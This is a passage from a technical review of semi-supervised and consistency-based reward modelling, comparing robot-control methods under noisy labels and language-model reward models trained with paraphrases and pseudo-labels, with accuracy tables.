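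On the walker, at an error rate of 20%, SURF's return was 424 with random mistakes and 155 when the mistakes fell mainly on similar clips. PEBBLE's returns were 563 and 593. SURF's threshold should offer some protection against mistakes on similar clips, because the reward model is seldom confident about such pairs and would rarely copy those mistakes. The walker results don't support this, but they may be due to chance, because on the quadruped SURF did better with mistakes on similar clips than with random ones.

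Li and colleagues also used vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, as teachers. They asked three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 VL model which of two images came closer to a goal, either balancing a pole on a cart or moving a football into a net. The error rates on the pole task were 46% for the smallest model, 7% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. On the football task they were 46%, 36% and 30%. Most mistakes involved similar images, although in one case the model missed a ball that was already in the net.

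The agent still learned a good deal about balancing the pole from the smallest model. Its return was −201 (higher is better), compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. Confusing two nearly identical pole angles does little harm if the clear cases are correct. But with the middle model, the agent did worse than with random mistakes at the same rate, and it did not learn to score in football from any of the models. The results for the larger models come from single runs.

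### Human teachers

Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Each student answered 100 comparisons for RIME and 100 for PEBBLE. The program mixed the two sets of clips, so the students didn't know which method they were training. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the task. The robot trained with RIME learned consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed the one trained with PEBBLE.

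If the students had disagreed with the experts' formula at random, 100 answers would have carried about three bits of information in total, barely enough to pick one of eight behaviours. In simulation, RIME failed on the cheetah with 40% random mistakes even when it had 10,000 comparisons. The students' answers must therefore have been more informative than answers with the same rate of random mistakes. The students probably disagreed with the formula mostly on close pairs, and some of the disagreement may reflect a different idea of a good backflip. So tests with random mistakes may exaggerate the harm that a person with the same error rate would do.

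In the original PEBBLE experiments with people, Lee and colleagues were the trainers themselves. They knew what the robot was supposed to learn and how the program would use their answers, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with ordinary users.

Rajaram and colleagues randomly reversed up to 40% of the labels that people had provided. They tested An and colleagues' method, which, like SURF, trains a network on the comparisons and uses it to infer preferences for unlabelled clips. They didn't test SURF itself. On one set of recordings of a hopping robot, the method's score fell from 108 with the original labels to 29 when 20% were reversed, while the score of a reward model trained without inferred preferences fell from 90 to 68. But An and colleagues' method scored 55 when 40% of the labels were reversed, and on one set of recordings of a walking robot it scored about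 109 at every error rate. Methods that use inferred preferences can therefore fail badly when labels are wrong, but they don't always.

Luu and colleagues' VOTP still performed well with human labels, but it avoids the step that makes SURF vulnerable, which is having the reward model label its own training data.

A limited search found no experiment in which people supplied the comparisons for SURF. Park and colleagues explained that human teachers would make it hard to evaluate algorithms quickly and quantitatively. But a small test would take little human time. The students who taught the robot to do backflips each spent about five minutes labelling, or 20 minutes including time spent waiting for the program.

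## Consistency training for the reward models of language models

A person can judge two clips of a walking robot in a few seconds, but judging two answers to a question can take much longer. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, estimate that each comparison takes an expert five to ten minutes and costs $10 to $30. Unlabelled responses are cheap, because a language model can write any number of them.

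A language model's reward model takes a prompt x and a complete response y and gives the response one score, r(x, y), instead of a score for every step. The Bradley-Terry formula applies as before. Temporal cropping makes little sense, since a shortened answer may have lost its conclusion. The natural augmentation is a paraphrase, which UDA had already produced by back-translation. Consistency training may help less here because the network starts from a pretrained language model.

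SURF combined consistency with pseudo-labels, but most work on language models uses only one of the two. Researchers train on paraphrases to make scores more reliable, and use pseudo-labels to replace human judgments.

### Scoring paraphrases alike

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested how much reward models depend on wording. They took RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, and altered the text in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some alterations were paraphrases or typing errors. Others put quotation marks around the text or added the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs in a pair. The ten reward models they tested often lost accuracy, sometimes falling below chance. In the maths problems, the correct solution always had its answer in a box and the wrong one always had it under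 a heading. Swapping the two formats could lower accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

They then trained a more robust model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses. Another language model, Llama-3-70B, paraphrased each response y into ỹ. If s is the rating, the new loss is

E[ (r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))² ],

with α = 10. The first term fits the rating and the second penalises any difference between the two scores. (HelpSteer2 has five ratings per response, which the model predicts separately and then combines into one score.) For comparison, they also trained a model with ordinary augmentation, which gives the paraphrase the same rating as the original:

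E[ (r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, ỹ) − s)² ].

The two losses are more alike than they look. If a and b are the scores of the original and the paraphrase, and m is their average, then

(a − s)² + (b − s)² = 2(m − s)² + ½(a − b)².

Ordinary augmentation therefore already includes a consistency penalty, with a weight of one half instead of ten. Suppose the rating is 3 and the model scores the original at 3.2 and the paraphrase at 2.6. The augmentation loss is 0.20, while the loss with the stronger penalty is 3.64, nearly all of it from the difference between the two scores.

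The table shows how often each model preferred the better response, first on the original text and then on the altered text.

| RewardBench subset | Standard training | Augmentation | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
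| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy on every subset, and roughly halved it on Chat and Chat Hard. But a drop can also shrink because accuracy on the original text falls. This accounted for about half of the improvement on Chat Hard, which tests subtle differences between responses, and all of it on Safety, where the standard model remained more accurate even on altered text. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on the original benchmark may partly reflect overfitting. Memorised answers can't easily explain the gap here, since all three models trained on HelpSteer2, but shortcuts such as the boxed answers might.

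The penalty helped less with paraphrases, the alteration used in training, than with some other alterations. On Chat, the drop caused by paraphrasing shrank from 5.0 to 1.4 points, but on Chat Hard it hardly changed, and on Reasoning it grew from 4.9 to 5.5. The average drop across the other alterations shrank on every subset, for example from 21.9 to 16.6 points on Reasoning. Training on paraphrases evidently made the model less dependent on surface details in general.

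Wu and colleagues also used the reward models to improve a language model's answers. In one test, the language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt and the reward model picked the best. In another, they trained the language model on the picked responses. Llama-3-70B, acting as the judge, preferred the results from the consistent reward model to those from the standard one in up to 59% of cases. It had also written the paraphrases, so some of this advantage may reflect a bias towards certain wording. The comparison also left out the reward model trained with ordinary augmentation, so the stronger penalty may not account for all of the advantage.

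None of these experiments shows a reduction in the number of human labels needed. All three reward models trained on the same ratings, and the one with the penalty was less accurate on unaltered text. The penalty doesn't use the rating s, so it could also apply to unrated responses, but Wu and colleagues used it only on rated ones.

### Edits that change the quality

A paraphrase doesn't always deserve the same score as the original. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, an eight-word answer about sea animals becomes a 14-word answer. A person might rate the two differently, since HelpSteer2's ratings include one for verbosity. It does more harm if the paraphraser gets a digit wrong, such as by changing an angle of 76° to 67°, because the penalty then trains the reward model to score the wrong answer as highly as the right one. This is the similarity trap applied to text, and Wu and colleagues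 guarded against it only with small-scale manual checks.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, studied vision-language models that score a robot's progress towards a written goal from 1 to 5. Human annotators checked 210 machine-written paraphrases of such goals and found that 25, or 12%, had changed the meaning. A filter that rejected a paraphrase if any of three language models objected caught 24 of the 25, but also rejected 17 that the annotators had accepted. Filtering can therefore remove most bad paraphrases of short instructions, but long answers contain more details that could change.

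Even with filtered paraphrases, the scores were often inconsistent. When only individual words changed, GPT-5.1 gave the same robot behaviour both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5) in 15% of cases. This rose to 30% when the paraphrases described the result instead of the action, or the reverse. Each case had about nine paraphrases, and one contradiction among them was enough for the case to count as inconsistent. Individual paraphrases reversed the judgment only 4% and 10% of the time, respectively. RoboReward-4B, a small model trained on scored robot behaviour, gave contradictory scores in only 3% and 9% of cases and was much more accurate. Training on relevant labels can evidently make a reward model more consistent as well as more accurate.

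Tone and format can also be part of what the user wants. *RMGAP* (2026) tests this with sets of four responses in different styles, each paired with a prompt that it suits best. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery is the best response to a request for a legal definition, while a chatty explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt comes in three wordings. Four recent reward models averaged between 65% and 70% accuracy. A reward model that had learned to ignore style would fail this test, because whether a change of tone is harmless depends on the prompt.

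A reward model can also be consistent for a bad reason, because if it ignores the question, rewording the question never changes the score. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found nearly this problem in a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution. When the researchers paired maths solutions with the wrong questions, one model's reward typically fell by about 0.8, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B kept giving high rewards.

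Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, had already defined consistency as detecting such changes. Their test uses pairs of similar questions with different answers, such as the primary colours in additive and in subtractive colour mixing. A consistent reward model should score each answer higher with its own question than with the other. Given a question, models with seven billion parameters scored the right answer higher 53.6% of the time. Given an answer, they scored it higher with the right question 49.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50% on both tasks. The researchers' own majority vote on 100 examples was right about 82% of the time on both.

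Shen and colleagues tried to improve this with ConvexDA, which makes five copies of each labelled example with some words replaced by synonyms, then trains on one of the most distinctive copies in place of the original. They combined it with RewardFusion, which averages a response's score with those of similar training examples. Together, the two methods raised the scores to 57.3% and 54.1%, still far below the human level. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed, going from 75.6% to 75.9%.

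Training directly on pairs of similar questions worked better, reaching 64.2% and 62.9%. Shen and colleagues used such a reward model to train a chatbot, and human raters scored its answers 57.8% for usefulness, against 50.9% for a chatbot trained with the standard reward model. Factual accuracy and relevance were about the same for both. This benefit came from training the reward model to respond to differences between similar questions, so it isn't evidence for making the model less sensitive to them.

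Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained for both. In their method, Crome, a language model improves or worsens one quality of an answer, such as its factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, which trains the reward model to score them equally even if one is longer and better organised. Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 points, and by up to 13.2 points on Safety, the subset where Wu and colleagues' penalty had lowered accuracy. It was also more robust on reWordBench. The accuracy gains came from adding synthetic comparisons to existing ones, which is closer to saving labels than a gain in robustness alone, but the paper's main results don't show how many human comparisons Crome could replace.

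### Pseudo-labels for pairs of responses

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the saving more directly. Its method, SSRM, trains a reward model on a small labelled set. It then labels the remaining pairs with that model, keeps those with a confidence of at least 0.8, and trains again on the labelled and pseudo-labelled pairs. He, Wang and colleagues repeated this for three rounds. SSRM doesn't use paraphrasing, so it is pseudo-labelling without consistency regularisation. Its pseudo-labels have more influence than SURF's, because a pair at the 0.8 threshold pushes the prediction 20 times as hard as one at SURF's threshold of 0.99.

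The full dataset combined eight public collections with about 700,000 comparisons. He and colleagues hid most of the labels and measured accuracy on RewardBench. PairRM was already a trained reward model, so it received no further labels.

| Model | Labels used | Before pseudo-labels | After three rounds | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 43,750 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
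| PairRM | 0 | 58.0% | 70.1% | – |

Pseudo-labels closed 76% of the gap to full labelling for Gemma and 88% for Llama. Llama did this with a sixteenth of the labels, but that isn't a sixteenfold saving. To calculate the saving, we would need to know how many labels Llama needs to reach 84.2% without pseudo-labels. He and colleagues mention that training Llama on a quarter of the labels left little room for unlabelled data to help. If so, 175,000 labelled comparisons alone would come close to the full result, and the saving would be nearer fourfold. Some of the original labels came from AI systems, so not all of the saving would be in human work.

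The gains were uneven. Gemma's accuracy on Chat Hard stayed at about 36% after pseudo-labelling, well below chance. He et al. attribute this to a bias towards long answers, which raises accuracy on the Chat subset but lowers it on Chat Hard. Pseudo-labels from a model with such a bias will tend to repeat it. Gemma's calibration did improve over the three rounds, because the model had been underconfident and the confident labels corrected this.

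He et al. also used the Gemma reward models to label comparisons for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, by making preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the language model scored 2.29 with SSRM's labels and 1.76 with labels from the reward model before pseudo-labelling. The better reward model produced a better language model, though both scores are low.

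*MemReward* (2026) reports a similar reduction in the labels needed, using a graph to pass known rewards on to unlabelled responses. With 20% of the labels, it performed nearly as well as training with all of them. These labels were ground-truth rewards rather than human comparisons, so the result is little evidence of how well human preferences can be passed on to new responses.

### Pseudo-labels for single responses

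Many datasets contain only one good answer per question, with nothing to compare it with. Lee, Lim and colleagues' method, SSPO, uses such answers to train a language model directly. It measures a response's reward as the average log-probability that the model assigns to its words, times a constant. From the labelled pairs, SSPO estimates how the rewards of preferred and rejected responses are distributed, and picks the threshold that would misclassify the fewest responses. It then treats unpaired responses above the threshold as good and the rest as bad. Training starts with the labelled pairs and gradually shifts weight to the unpaired responses. With 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 unpaired responses, the weight on the pairs can fall to 3%.

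Lee and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a reward threshold separates all the preferred responses from all the rejected ones if the two groups' average rewards are far enough apart. With 611 pairs, equal spread in both groups and a probability of 95%, the theorem requires the averages to be about nine standard deviations apart. Their plots show substantial overlap between the groups early in training, so the guarantee is of little use at that stage, when the pseudo-labels are least reliable.

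The experiments compared SSPO with six other methods, including DPO and SSRM, using labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI judgments. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers.

| Language model | Labelled pairs | DPO | SSRM | Best of the six | SSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 611 | 17.0% | 14.9% | 18.2% | 26.7% |
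| Mistral-7B | 6,113 | 18.0% | 16.2% | 19.1% | 30.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 611 | 12.1% | 14.9% | 14.9% | 14.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 6,113 | 13.0% | 15.1% | 16.7% | 20.7% |

On Mistral, SSPO with 611 labelled pairs beat every other method with 6,113. At five to ten minutes per pair, an expert would need about 460 to 920 hours to label the other 5,502. This tenfold reduction in labels did not appear on Llama3, where SSPO with 611 pairs only matched the best alternative with the same number and lost to two methods with 6,113. SSRM did worse than DPO on Mistral, which suggests that 611 labels were too few for reliable pseudo-labels there, although a rival group ran this test of SSRM.

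The unpaired responses may also help by showing the language model good answers. In one example, SSPO's instructions for sewing on a button follow the step-by-step format of a similar answer in the unpaired data. A baseline that treated all the unpaired responses as good would test this explanation, but none of the six baselines does so. There is some evidence against the explanation, because Mistral's win rate was near 26% whether Lee and colleagues gave nine tenths of the weight to responses labelled good or to those labelled bad.

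Lee and colleagues also tested SSPO with wrong labels, but the results are harder to interpret. The task was to prefer short words to long ones, and they reversed half of the labels, so the labels carried no information. SSPO still reached 75.7% accuracy with ten labelled pairs, but only 56.3% with 100. The higher accuracy can't be due to the labels. It may come from the unpaired examples, or from the original language model assigning higher probabilities to short words.

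PerSPL applies pseudo-labels to individual users, whose preferences differ. The same response can count as good for one user and bad for another. This creates a problem with the scores, because the Bradley-Terry loss fixes only the gap between two responses to the same prompt. Suppose the better and worse responses score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. Both comparisons are right, but a single threshold would rate the worse response to the first prompt far above the better response to the second. Xu and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on the average score of each labelled pair,

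0.01 · E[ ((r⁺ + r⁻) / 2)² ],

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. In the example, centring both pairs on zero gives scores of 0.5 and −0.5 for each prompt, and a threshold of zero separates them correctly.

PerSPL first trains a model on only the user's comparisons. It then labels responses from a shared unlabelled pool for each user, leaves out those with uncertain labels, and trains a new model on the comparisons and the remaining labelled responses. It alternates between relabelling the pool and training in this way. The table compares PerSPL's accuracy with that of the strongest of seven baselines for users whose comparisons were available from the start. The fourth column gives PerSPL's accuracy when trained without the unlabelled responses.

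| Dataset | Labelled pairs per user | Strongest baseline | Labels alone | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 45 | 94.6% | – | 95.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | 50 | 70.7% | 70.9% | 71.6% |
| Reddit summaries | 100 | 70.0% | 69.4% | 70.7% |
| Reddit summaries | 150 | 70.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 25 | 81.3% | – | 83.0% |

Pseudo-labelling unlabelled responses raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.8 points in these tests, but lowered it by 2.9 to 6.5 points without the penalty on average scores. The Reddit and Chatbot Arena datasets record real people's choices, while the other two use simulated users.

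These gains are hard to convert into a number of labels saved. On the Reddit summaries, going from 100 to 150 labels per user didn't improve the version without unlabelled responses, so the results don't show how many labels that version would need to match PerSPL. PerSPL also started from an unusually strong model. It trains only a small addition to Skywork V2, an existing reward model that already scored 80.3% on Chatbot Arena without any of the user's labels. PerSPL therefore reduces the labelling needed from each new user, but only once the underlying model has been trained on other people's comparisons.

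Unlike SURF on the walker, PerSPL still gained from pseudo-labels when some labels were wrong. With 20% of the labels reversed on PersonalLLM, adding unlabelled responses raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7%. Training only a small part of the model may have helped, because it leaves less capacity to memorise wrong labels. The gain shrank to 0.7 points when the unlabelled responses came from different language models than the labelled ones.

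### Using both together

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* uses pseudo-labels and consistency under rewording to deal with wrong labels. A small network gives each labelled comparison a weight, and the language model trains on the weighted comparisons. The method then adjusts the weights so that the language model's preference between two responses stays the same when the prompt is translated from English to Chinese and back. Comparisons that make the model's preferences unstable should get less weight.

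The method rewrites only the prompt, because rewriting the responses might change which one is better. Wu and colleagues rewrote the responses instead, after paraphrased prompts worked less well in their preliminary tests. Rewriting the prompt can't introduce a wrong digit into an answer, but it doesn't train the model to ignore the wording of the answers it compares. On summaries and dialogue, the prompt-rewriting method outperformed several versions of DPO, most clearly when many labels were wrong. The experiments varied the share of wrong labels, so they measure how well the method tolerates them, not how few comparisons it needs.
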